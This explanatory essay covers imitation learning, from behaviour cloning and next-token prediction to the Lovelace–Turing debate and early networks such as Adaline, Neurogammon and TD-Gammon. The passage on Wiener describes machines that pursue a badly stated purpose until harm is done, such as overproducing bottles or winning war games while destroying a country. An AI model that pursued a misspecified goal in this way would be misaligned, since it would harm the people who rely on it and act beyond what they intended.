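# Imitation learning: from networks trained on their designers' decisions to what copying behaviour can and cannot capture

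## What imitation learning is

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. A computer records what a person sees and does while driving a car, steering a robot arm or playing a game. A learning program then adjusts a neural network until the network's choices resemble the recorded ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list driving, helicopter flight, robot control and game-playing among the uses of imitation learning. They say it is appealing because, in many tasks, good behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a formula. For example, almost anyone can pick up a cup in front of a camera, but very few people could write an equation that scores every possible grasp. Imitation learning is also called "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning".

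### Training a network on examples

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curve. It repeats this over several layers to produce its output numbers, which are meaningless if the weights are random.

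To train the network, a programmer collects example inputs, each paired with the output the network should produce. The computer runs an input through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the result is from the desired output. It then uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next pairs. After thousands or billions of these steps, the loss is low on the collected pairs and, if training has gone well, on similar inputs outside the collection.

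This is supervised learning, and the method is the same wherever the wanted outputs come from. They might be a doctor's diagnoses or the names of animals in photographs, and in imitation learning they are somebody's actions.

### Demonstrators, policies and rewards

The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour is recorded. Most papers write "expert", which is a little misleading because the mathematics does not require expertise. Foster and colleagues allow the demonstrator to behave in any way, good or bad. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), which is about ordering jobs in a schedule, the demonstrator is a search program, the situation is the list of jobs placed so far, and the action is the choice of the next job.

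A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. It is usually written π(a|s), read as "the probability of a, given s". The demonstrator has a policy, which outsiders know only through the record, and the trained network is another policy that should resemble it.

The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in one run of a task. A ten-minute drive with ten steering decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000. Each steering decision affects the next view of the road, unlike in photograph labelling, where a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph. Small copying errors can therefore lead the learner into situations the demonstrator never showed, where it can make larger errors. This is called compounding error.

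A reward function expresses a goal in numbers by scoring situations or actions, such as one point for a won game or minus a hundred for a collision. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to higher reward more likely. It can learn without a demonstrator, but somebody has to supply the reward function, and training takes many steps of interaction, thousands or millions according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

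An imitation learner usually receives no reward. Foster and colleagues include a reward function in their equations only so that researchers can evaluate the learner, which never receives the reward. They write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects, on average, over a whole run. The shortfall of the copy is then J(demonstrator) − J(copy).

### The behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning: supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. For a record of N pairs of situation and action, its loss is

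L(π) = −(1/N) × [log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(a_N|s_N)]

or, in words, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded situations and actions. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the recorded action a probability of 1 pays nothing for that pair. At a probability of one half it pays 0.69, at one in a hundred 4.6, and as the probability approaches zero the penalty grows without limit.

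Suppose the record contains the same road junction ten times, and the driver turned left seven times and right three times. A network that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at this junction. If it gives left 0.9, the loss rises to 0.76, because each of the three right turns, now given only 0.1, adds a large loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives left exactly 0.7. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the network towards the demonstrator's own frequencies, not towards the most common choice or the better one. If every left turn ended in a traffic jam, the loss would still be lowest at 0.7, because the formula does not include what happened after the turn.

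The remaining 0.61 is the entropy of the driver's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and no amount of training removes it. In general the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the demonstrator + divergence of the copy from the demonstrator

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves the identity for language models. Because the entropy does not depend on the network's weights, lowering the loss is the same as bringing the copy closer to the demonstrator.

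The loss is an average over recorded situations only, so it doesn't measure how the network behaves in situations missing from the record. That behaviour depends on how the network generalises, and two networks with identical losses may generalise quite differently.

The record normally holds only the action the demonstrator took. When the demonstrator is a network, its full probabilities may be available too, so a copy can learn from "80% right, 20% left" instead of a single right turn. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish it from imitation learning for this reason. The two overlap when the copying network is trained only on the other's chosen outputs.

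### Human text as a record of behaviour

A language model is a network that continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the first and longest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The loss, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives it, is the average of

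−log p(next token | text so far)

This is the behaviour cloning loss in different notation. The situation s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, the policy π is the model's set of probabilities p, and the horizon is the length of the text. Each action changes the situation only by adding one token to the end of the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

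*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives a small example. In the training text, "The quick brown fox" is followed by "jumps". An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 words would give "jumps" a probability of one in 32,000 and receive a penalty of 10.37. Training raises the probability of "jumps" after those words, and of the actual next word at every other position in the collection.

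In this case many people, including scientists, schoolchildren and advertisers, wrote the demonstrations. The argument about frequencies applies to them as it did to the driver. If seven in ten people would continue a passage one way and three in ten another, the loss is lowest for a model that reproduces that split. Developers usually then train their chat models in other ways, including reinforcement learning, so the equivalence holds only for this first stage.

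### Outputs, procedure and goal

Copying a person can mean copying their outputs, their procedure or their goal. A pupil who writes down the answers from a classmate's page of long division copies the outputs. A pupil who learns the classmate's method copies the procedure, and can then solve problems that were not on the page. A pupil who adopts the classmate's purpose, such as splitting a restaurant bill fairly, copies the goal, and can pursue it with a calculator. All three may give the same answers to the original problems.

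*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) measured how much it can matter whether a network copies a demonstrator's outputs or its procedure. The demonstrator was a program that finds its way through mazes. It searches outwards from its starting square until it reaches the target, then traces the path back to find the right first step. One network learned from mazes paired with that step, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. Another learned to reproduce each stage of the search before giving the step. On mazes with a new layout, the network trained on the search succeeded every time, while the one trained only on steps never did.

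Both networks minimised a loss of the same form, but the second was trained on a longer record that included the intermediate stages. Whether behaviour cloning copies a procedure therefore depends largely on whether anyone recorded it. Recording it is easy when the demonstrator is a program that can print out its intermediate steps, but people have to be asked to explain theirs. *Thought Cloning* (2023) describes training on records that pair each action with a sentence stating the thought behind it. Written text falls in between, because it can include much of the author's procedure, as a worked proof does, or none of it, as in an answer key.

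Psychologists have long wanted to separate copied actions from copied goals in animals, and they use "imitation" more narrowly, to mean copying the bodily action. An animal that reproduces only the result is "emulating". Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, point out that experiments often fail to tell the two apart because, if a finger presses a recessed button, anyone who reproduces the result will appear to have copied the action. They therefore showed some chimpanzees an action the animals could not repeat. A peanut lay out of reach at the bottom of a tube and would float up if the tube filled with water. Some animals watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube. Others watched a human pour it from a bottle, and had no bottle themselves. Both groups then succeeded by spitting more often than they had before, and the researchers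 found no difference between them, so seeing the result may have been enough. With fewer than twenty animals in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the action.

### The corridor and the mug

A much smaller example is enough for machines. A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A person starts on square 3 and walks right to square 5, where there is a mug. The record contains two decisions, to step right on square 3 and to step right on square 4, so the horizon is 2.

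Suppose one copier learns to step right and another learns to get to the mug. Both give a probability of 1 to both recorded actions, so both have a behaviour cloning loss of exactly zero, and more recordings of the same walk would not separate them. If somebody moves the mug to square 1, the first copier still walks to square 5, while the second turns left. The loss could not distinguish them because no recorded pair shows a person on square 3 with the mug on the left. If the network's input is only the square number, without the position of the mug, it cannot learn to follow the mug at all.

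However, moving the mug does not fully test whether a system has a goal, which here means an outcome it will pursue by other means when its usual means are blocked. A system following the rule "step towards the mug" can handle a moved mug, but it would keep walking into a box placed across the corridor. A system with the goal of reaching the mug would climb over the box or push it aside.

Infants seem to pass the version with the moved mug, at least as observers. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment by Woodward in which babies of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. The experimenter then swapped the objects. The babies showed renewed interest when the hand went to the old place and took the other object, which suggests that they had understood the earlier reaches as aimed at the object rather than its location.

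Robots trained on demonstrations often do worse when the scene changes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on a standard set of simulated tasks. The models scored above 90% when the objects were roughly where they had been in training. When the researchers moved the objects, success rates mostly fell to zero or near zero, although one model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, a model still reached out and closed its gripper where the bottle used to be.

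Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A later experiment suggests that memorisation is only part of the explanation, at least for π0.5. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the requested object was swapped with another, judging by where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always went to the object's old place. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, or 29 by a stricter count. The researchers then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction influences the arm inside the network. One route runs through the camera image, where the object's name helps to pick it out. Blocking this route cut the successes from 29 to 0. The other runs directly from the instruction to the movement, and blocking it raised the successes from 29 to 64. So π0.5 had learned something like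 both copiers, and the copier of actions usually determined where the arm went. Tests with the objects in their original places could not have revealed this, since π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

Much of the argument about imitation concerns which of the two copiers training produces and what each can do. Can a machine trained on its designer's decisions produce anything except the designer's own thought? How fast do small errors grow as the number of steps increases? What does a record of behaviour leave out, and can anyone infer from it the reward function the behaviour served, as inverse reinforcement learning attempts? Does a system trained only to imitate develop goals? When does a copy outperform the people or programs it learned from?

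## The early argument that a machine only returns what its designer put in

Doubts that a machine can go beyond its designer are much older than neural networks. In the 1830s Charles Babbage, a mathematician at Cambridge, planned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer made of wheels and cards, which he never finished. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that holds for every machine, a network trained on its designer's decisions can only reproduce those decisions.

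### Turing's reply to Lovelace

The best-known reply came from Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew of, and that her remark didn't rule out a machine that learns. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too. This doesn't prove that any of them can, but it makes the question one about programs rather than hardware.

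Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that a person's original work may also have come from what they were taught, so people might fail the same test. He preferred to discuss whether a machine can surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had guessed at a result instead of working it out. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine, and he answered that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us.

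Surprise by itself is weak evidence that a machine returns more than its designer put in, because a machine can also surprise people when it is faulty or when they have made a mistake. In one of Turing's examples, he was surprised because he had carelessly assumed that a voltage was the same in two places. His stronger point is that knowing a fact doesn't mean immediately knowing everything that follows from it, though he wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume it does. For example, an engineer can know the rules of multiplication perfectly and build a machine that multiplies, but not know the product of 3,540,675,445 and 7,076,345,687 until the machine calculates it.

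Turing also expected machines to change their own programs after observing the results of their behaviour. At the end of the paper he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He thought the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Ten years later, programs that learned from experience existed, and two people who knew them well disagreed about what they showed. One was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought the belief was false, and also dangerous because it led people to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine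 was doing.

Wiener's main evidence was checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces it has won and how freely its pieces can move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and looks for weights that would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener said such programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and that their tactics could be quite unforeseen.

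Wiener then warned that a machine may work so fast that people understand its behaviour only after the damage has happened. It may also pursue a badly stated purpose. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, he may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points but destroy the country, if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants.

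Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known of these checkers programs, answered Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In the passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and repeated that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out that has not gone in. He wrote that the intentions a machine seems to show are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

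Wiener agreed with Samuel that people put the purpose into the machine, but he worried that they would put in the wrong one. In his bottle factory example, every "intention" of the machine comes from the programmer's specification, as Samuel says, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. In writing "as specified in advance", Samuel equates what a programmer intends with what the programmer specifies, but the two differ in all of Wiener's examples. The subsidiary intentions are a further difficulty for Samuel, because if a program derives them by a long calculation, its programmer may not know what they are until the program acts on them.

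Samuel doesn't seem to have changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man. He later commented on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an article in which Wiener took a milder view of computers, and referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### The argument in steps

Lovelace, Samuel and the people Wiener was criticising did not all mean the same thing, but the argument about what a machine can produce comes to roughly this:

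1. A machine does only what its program makes it do.
2. The designer wrote the program.
3. Whoever writes a program already has in mind everything it will produce.
4. So the machine produces nothing that its designer did not already have in mind.

Premise 1 is nearly right. Samuel allowed for malfunctions, and Turing described computers that in effect throw dice, but neither malfunctions nor randomness gives a machine much originality. A more important exception is that a program's output also depends on its input. After a hundred games, a learning program's play depends partly on its opponents' moves, which its designer did not choose.

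The claim that the designer wrote the program also needs qualifying. Samuel wrote the instructions for changing the weights, but not the weights the program ended up with. The gap between what the programmer writes and what the computer sets is much larger in a neural network, where a fairly short training procedure sets millions or billions of weights. A defender of the argument can reply that the designer wrote the weights indirectly, by writing the procedure that produced them. That seems fair, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 3.

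Premise 3 is false, as the multiplying machine already shows. The argument seems plausible because "put in" can mean either "determined" or "thought of". A calculator's design and inputs determine the product of two large numbers, even though the engineer has not thought of that product. Similarly, Euclid's axioms determine every theorem that follows from them, but nobody who has just read the axioms knows all the theorems. In the first sense, it may well be true that a machine returns only what was put in, but this doesn't limit how clever or unexpected its output can be.

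### What Samuel put into his checkers program

Checkers is a harder test than multiplication because it requires judgement. According to Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a search through all the possible games of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. No computer can do that, so Samuel's program looked only a few moves ahead and then estimated how good each resulting position was. The estimate was a weighted sum:

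score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

where each feature was something Samuel thought might matter, such as control of the centre of the board. The program then worked backwards from those positions, assuming that each player would choose the move with the best score for their own side.

Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the list of features, and the methods for looking ahead and changing the weights. He also fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, which gave the program a goal. The program set the other weights as it played. At each turn it compared the current position's score with the one it got by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program had been underrating the position, so it gave more weight to features that tended to have large values at such moments. It also dropped features that seemed useless and tried others from Samuel's list.

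A few unusual positions could easily have upset this process. Minsky describes how Samuel dealt with this by having the program keep running averages. Early in training, each new result counted for 1/16 of the average. This share fell in steps to 1/256, so the program could learn quickly at first without large swings in its weights, and later results changed it only slowly.

Samuel later also trained the program on recorded games between masters. It ranked the legal moves in each recorded position, and he adjusted its scoring so that the move the master had played would rank higher. This was an early form of imitation learning, but the masters were much better players than Samuel, the program's designer, so a program that copied them well could have beaten him without discovering anything.

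Reports of the program's strength in 1960 were respectful but modest. Wiener wrote that programs like it could beat their programmer but were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they used the same strategy throughout the game. Minsky called Samuel's program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability. That is not a very high standard, and a programmer did not have to be a great player to reach it. Even so, one program that beats its designer refutes the claim that no machine can do better than its designer. Samuel wrote all the rules by which the weights changed, and the program still played better than he could.

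### Giving the answers or giving a test for them

Minsky accepted that "a computer can do, in a sense, only what it is told to do," but argued that a programmer who can't solve a problem can tell a computer to search for a solution, provided there is some way to recognise one. He made the same point about learning by reward, where the trainer need not know how to solve the problem, only how to detect success, failure or improvement. *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, reprinted both his paper and Turing's. Together the two papers give the standard reply to the idea that a program can be no better than its programmer.

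Noughts and crosses shows the difference. Suppose somebody who plays badly writes out a table with a reply to every position. A machine that follows the table will make every mistake in it, and will lose whenever its author would have lost. Now suppose the same person writes down only the rules, a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and an instruction to try every continuation and work back from the end. Nine squares can be filled in 362,880 orders (9 × 8 × … × 1), so a computer can try them all. The resulting machine never loses, even though its author plays badly.

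Premise 3 is true of the table, because its author had every answer in mind and the machine can only look them up. The argument therefore holds for machines that repeat given answers, but not for machines that search for answers that meet a given test.

Behaviour cloning is closer to the table. The computer searches for weights, but it judges them by how closely the network's moves match the record, so the network learns the demonstrator's losing moves along with the good ones. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network Neurogammon had this problem because he trained it on his own choices of move, whereas his later TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. The argument still doesn't settle how good an imitator can become, because the imitator may do better or worse than its demonstrator in situations missing from the record. The master games also show that the demonstrators whose decisions an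 imitator returns need not include its designer.

### Networks modelled on the brain

A designer can also build their own idea of how thinking works into a machine, instead of answers or a test for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, criticised this approach in his 2008 essay *Dreams of AI Design*, on the site Read the Sequences. He argues that having a mind teaches people very little about how minds work, because nearly all of the brain's work is hidden from them. When they predict what a "contemplative" person will do, they imagine being contemplative themselves and see what comes to mind. This works well enough for predicting people, but an engineer can't build a machine from it. Someone who draws a diagram of boxes labelled with words such as "knowledge" has named the parts without explaining what happens inside them.

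According to the essay, the same is true of a designer who builds a large neural network "just like the human brain" and expects intelligence to emerge. Yudkowsky's examples of real understanding include Bayes' theorem, which replaces the feeling that something is good evidence with a calculation, and the search tree in chess, which replaces the idea of a "good move" with a procedure for finding one. He suggests asking designers to explain, without mentioning humans, why their AI will work. Such an explanation is possible for an aeroplane, which would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

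Samuel also gave his checkers program a search tree, which could pick moves without him knowing how his own mind picked them. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore different from Lovelace's. Lovelace doubted that a machine could do more than its designer knew how to order, while Yudkowsky doubted that designers who relied on resemblance had ordered anything definite.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Failure by Analogy*, applied the objection to the networks of the time. He wrote that a network trained by the usual method resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and asked why anyone should compare it with a human brain instead of an earthworm's. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence, including buying a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain and running the most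 advanced available neural network on it. Yudkowsky granted that two of the others, duplicating a brain part by part and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources. He didn't call the rest impossible, but thought that hopes held without insight tend to be unjustified.

Neural networks have since done far better than a reader of these essays would expect. Today's leading language models are neural networks, and their developers built them without the step-by-step account of intelligence that Yudkowsky asked for. Minsky also misjudged this in 1960, when he doubted that gradual, statistical learning should play a central role in intelligent machines. The narrower point about analogy still seems right, because resemblance to the brain doesn't explain why the networks work. Their designers gave them a loss to reduce and a way to reduce it, which are an objective and a search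 in Minsky's sense. The designers could specify both without knowing what the search would find.

In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He thought an AI would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out, and he hoped developers would build this up by sharing standards and content. He was right that this knowledge mattered, but language models acquired much of it from fairly raw data, by learning to predict text that people had written for other purposes.

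In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky also argued that people who build an AI without understanding it can't predict that it will behave well. This objection, which is close to Wiener's worry, applies whether or not networks succeed. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people could come to understand intelligence but are still a long way from doing so.

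## Early networks trained on their makers' own decisions

Lovelace's objection fits some early neural networks better than it fits Samuel's checkers program, because their builders supplied the answers by recording their own decisions and training the networks to repeat them. The earliest of these networks performed a balancing trick. The best documented ones played backgammon, where thousands of test games show how such a network compares with the person whose decisions it copied, and with a network trained without anyone's decisions to copy.

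### Balancing a pole

In about 1960 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University developed the Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron". McGahan and Treado (1964), in *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices*, explain how it works. Each input p is either +1 or −1. The Adaline multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one extra weight, w₀, and outputs only the sign of the total:

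output = sign(w₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_n p_n)

Widrow and F. W. Smith used an Adaline to balance a pole hinged to a motor-driven cart. The cart had to keep moving to stop the pole from falling, much as a person has to keep moving their hand to balance a broom. The Adaline's inputs were the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed, coded as patterns of +1s and −1s. Its two possible outputs drove the cart left or right. A human controller showed which way to drive, and training adjusted the weights until the Adaline made the same choices. Widrow and Smith published *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* in 1964, and Widrow later wrote an account called *The Original Adaptive Neural Net Broom-Balancer*.

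McGahan and Treado describe one training rule that compares the total with a target, which could be +1 for "right", and divides the error equally among the weights. Suppose an Adaline has four weights, and its total is −0.6 when the person drives right. The error is 1.6, so each weight changes by 0.4. Weights with an input of +1 go up, weights with an input of −1 go down, and the total becomes exactly +1. The extra weight, w₀, behaves as if its input were always +1. Training on the next example may move the total for this one away from +1, so training goes through the examples repeatedly.

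A single Adaline can't copy every rule. With two inputs, for example, no choice of weights gives +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. With four inputs there are 65,536 possible rules, and an Adaline can represent only 1,882 of them. Balancing a pole is an easy case because a weighted sum is nearly enough. The cart should move towards the side on which the pole is leaning or falling, and the weights determine how much the lean and the fall each matter.

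Tolat and Widrow later showed that a single Adaline could balance a pole using crude images. Their 1988 system received two images of 5 by 11 pixels, taken a tenth of a second apart, so their difference showed how the pole was moving. It had 110 weights plus a bias weight, and learned from 4,225 pairs of images, each labelled with the direction a teacher chose. In simulation it kept the pole up, although the training examples covered only a fraction of the possible states.

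The training rule checked only whether the Adaline agreed with the teacher, not whether the pole stayed up.

### A backgammon network trained on hand-scored moves

By the late 1980s researchers could train networks with several layers. One of these, ALVINN, copied a human driver's steering. Gerald Tesauro, a strong backgammon player then at the University of Illinois, and Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University applied the same method to backgammon.

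In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 places, called points. A player can hit an opponent's piece that is alone on a point and send it back to the start, while two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there. The game has about 10²⁰ possible positions. Looking far ahead is impractical because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, or over 400 possibilities. Good players mostly judge positions by eye, which made the game look suitable for a neural network.

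*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes a network that Tesauro and Sejnowski presented in 1987. An ordinary program listed the legal moves, the network scored each one, and the program played the highest-scoring move. Most of the network's 459 inputs described how many pieces stood on each point before and after the move, and the rest gave facts that Tesauro and Sejnowski had judged useful, such as how exposed White's single pieces were. The best version had two hidden layers of 24 units each and one output, the score.

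Tesauro created the training targets himself. He went through 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll, and scored as many of the legal moves as he could, from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. The training program skipped most of the unscored moves and gave the rest random targets between −65 and +35, a range that leaned negative because unscored moves were more likely to be bad than good. The best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 45% for a network trained without the random targets.

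The network did even worse without the hand-chosen facts, winning only 41% of its games. For comparison, Tesauro estimated in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that human beginners beat Gammontool about 40% of the time, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

Some of the network's errors came from the way its makers had described the board. In an early version, the same input switched on when a move took control of a point and when it added pieces to a point White already controlled. Taking control of certain points is very valuable, so the network learned to give high scores to moves that switched on that input. It then piled up pieces on those points for no good reason, which Tesauro had never recommended. The network stopped doing this when Tesauro and Sejnowski gave the two kinds of move separate inputs. They also had to choose the training positions carefully,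 because when the positions came from ordinary play, the common principles came up repeatedly and the network failed to learn the rare ones.

Tesauro then played 20 games against a version with 48 hidden units and lost, 11 games to 9. He described the match in a report called *Neural Network Defeats Creator in Backgammon Match*. In nine of the games the network made at least one blunder about as serious as giving away a piece in chess, but it won five of those nine thanks to good dice. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would normally win 35–40% of its games against an expert. A player who wins 40% of the time will win at least 11 games out of 20 in about one match in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the network played better than Tesauro.

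The blunders fell into recognisable types, and Tesauro and Sejnowski expected more examples to fix many of them. They were less hopeful about subtle mistakes, which they put down to missing knowledge of ideas such as timing. They pointed out that the scores marked moves as good or bad without giving the teacher's reasons, and that nothing in the training represented the object of the game or the consequences of a move.

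Tesauro and Sejnowski used a teacher because programs that learned from the results of their own moves had so far been much less efficient at reaching a high standard. They thought this was partly because a teacher provides more and better information than the result of a game.

### Comparison training and Neurogammon

Scoring moves by hand was slow, and it was unnatural because experts usually choose between moves without giving each one a number. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro therefore recorded his decisions instead. He played both sides of 400 games and kept only the positions and the moves he chose.

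Each decision became a set of comparisons. If there were 20 legal moves, the position after the chosen move should beat the position after each of the other 19. The network consisted of two identical halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number V. The output depended on the difference:

output = σ(V(a) − V(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If V(a) is 2 and V(b) is 1, the output is 0.73. If Tesauro had chosen the move leading to a, the target was 1, so training raised V(a) and lowered V(b). Swapping the positions gives 0.27, so the network ranks a above b regardless of which comes first. The network also can't rank a above b, b above c and c above a, because V gives each position a single number.

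Tesauro trained separate networks for four kinds of endgame position and one for everything else. On positions outside the training set, the general network picked his move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a network trained on scores. It had about 300 weights instead of 8,000 and no hidden layer, so V was a weighted sum like the one in Samuel's checkers program. Adding hidden units didn't improve the results, and Tesauro couldn't explain why.

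The combined program won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool and about 42% of 400 games against Tesauro. Its predecessor had won 59% and an estimated 35%. The combined program also blundered less often, and its mistakes were easier to understand.

The comparisons still contained no information about who won, so the losing side's moves counted as just as correct as the winner's.

Neurogammon, the program that grew out of this work, entered the first Computer Olympiad in London in 1989. Tesauro (1989), in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, reports that it won all five of its matches, and that no learning program had won a tournament before. It played like a strong intermediate human player, well enough to beat the other programs but not the best people.

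### TD-Gammon and learning from self-play

Tesauro moved to IBM and tried the approach that had looked so inefficient in 1987. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, with no recorded moves to copy. Its network took in a position and estimated White's chance of winning. (The full program had four outputs, so that it could also predict wins worth double.)

A player who loses after 50 moves doesn't know which of them was to blame. TD-Gammon dealt with this by temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, a method due to Richard Sutton in which each estimate serves as a target for the one before it. One step of training went like this:

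1. The network estimates P_t, White's chance of winning from the current position.
2. The program rolls the dice and tries every legal move. For White it plays the move with the highest estimate, and for Black the one with the lowest.
3. The network's estimate for the new position is P_{t+1}. If it is higher than P_t, the earlier estimate was probably too low.
4. The computer changes the weights to move the earlier estimates towards the new one.
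5. When the game ends, the actual result, 1 if White won and 0 if Black won, takes the place of P_{t+1}.

The formula for the fourth step is

change in weights = α × (P_{t+1} − P_t) × (∇P_t + λ∇P_{t−1} + λ²∇P_{t−2} + …)

The gradient ∇P_t lists how much the estimate P_t would rise if each weight rose slightly, so adding a little of the gradient to the weights raises the estimate. The step size is α, and λ sets how strongly a surprise affects the estimates for earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

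Suppose the estimates for three positions in a row are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, and then White wins, which counts as 1. The rise of 0.05 raises the estimate for the first position. The fall of 0.15 lowers the estimate for the second position at full strength and the first at 0.7 of that strength. The win is 0.60 above the last estimate, so it raises the estimate for the third position at full strength, the second at 0.7 and the first at 0.49. Over many games, the results gradually affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

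Tesauro did not expect much from self-play. The networks' weights were random at first, so both sides played random moves, and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. These untrained networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool. But Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that after a few thousand games, the networks had learned to hit the opponent's single pieces and avoid leaving their own exposed. They learned more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands of games.

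### Self-play against expert data

To compare the methods, Tesauro also trained networks on more than 15,000 positions from a database of human expert play. Like the self-play networks, they received only the raw board, without hand-chosen facts. The best self-play network, which had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, beat the best expert-trained network in 55% of 10,000 games. It also played as well as Neurogammon, whose inputs did include hand-chosen facts.

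Tesauro then gave Neurogammon's hand-chosen facts to a larger self-play network with 80 hidden units, and trained it for more than 300,000 games. It won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. The results against Gammontool make it possible to compare the value of self-play with the value of expert knowledge in the inputs:

| Inputs | Trained on expert moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
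| Raw board only | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| With hand-chosen facts | 65% (Neurogammon) | 73% |

Training on self-play instead of expert moves added seven or eight percentage points, and including the hand-chosen facts added about six or seven. The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged the world's best players used both self-play and Tesauro's knowledge of what to look for on the board, although the program is famous for learning without human knowledge.

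In the first test of those versions, the former world champion Bill Robertie won 18 games and the network 13. A later version, which also looked a little way ahead before moving, finished a 40-game session against him one point behind.

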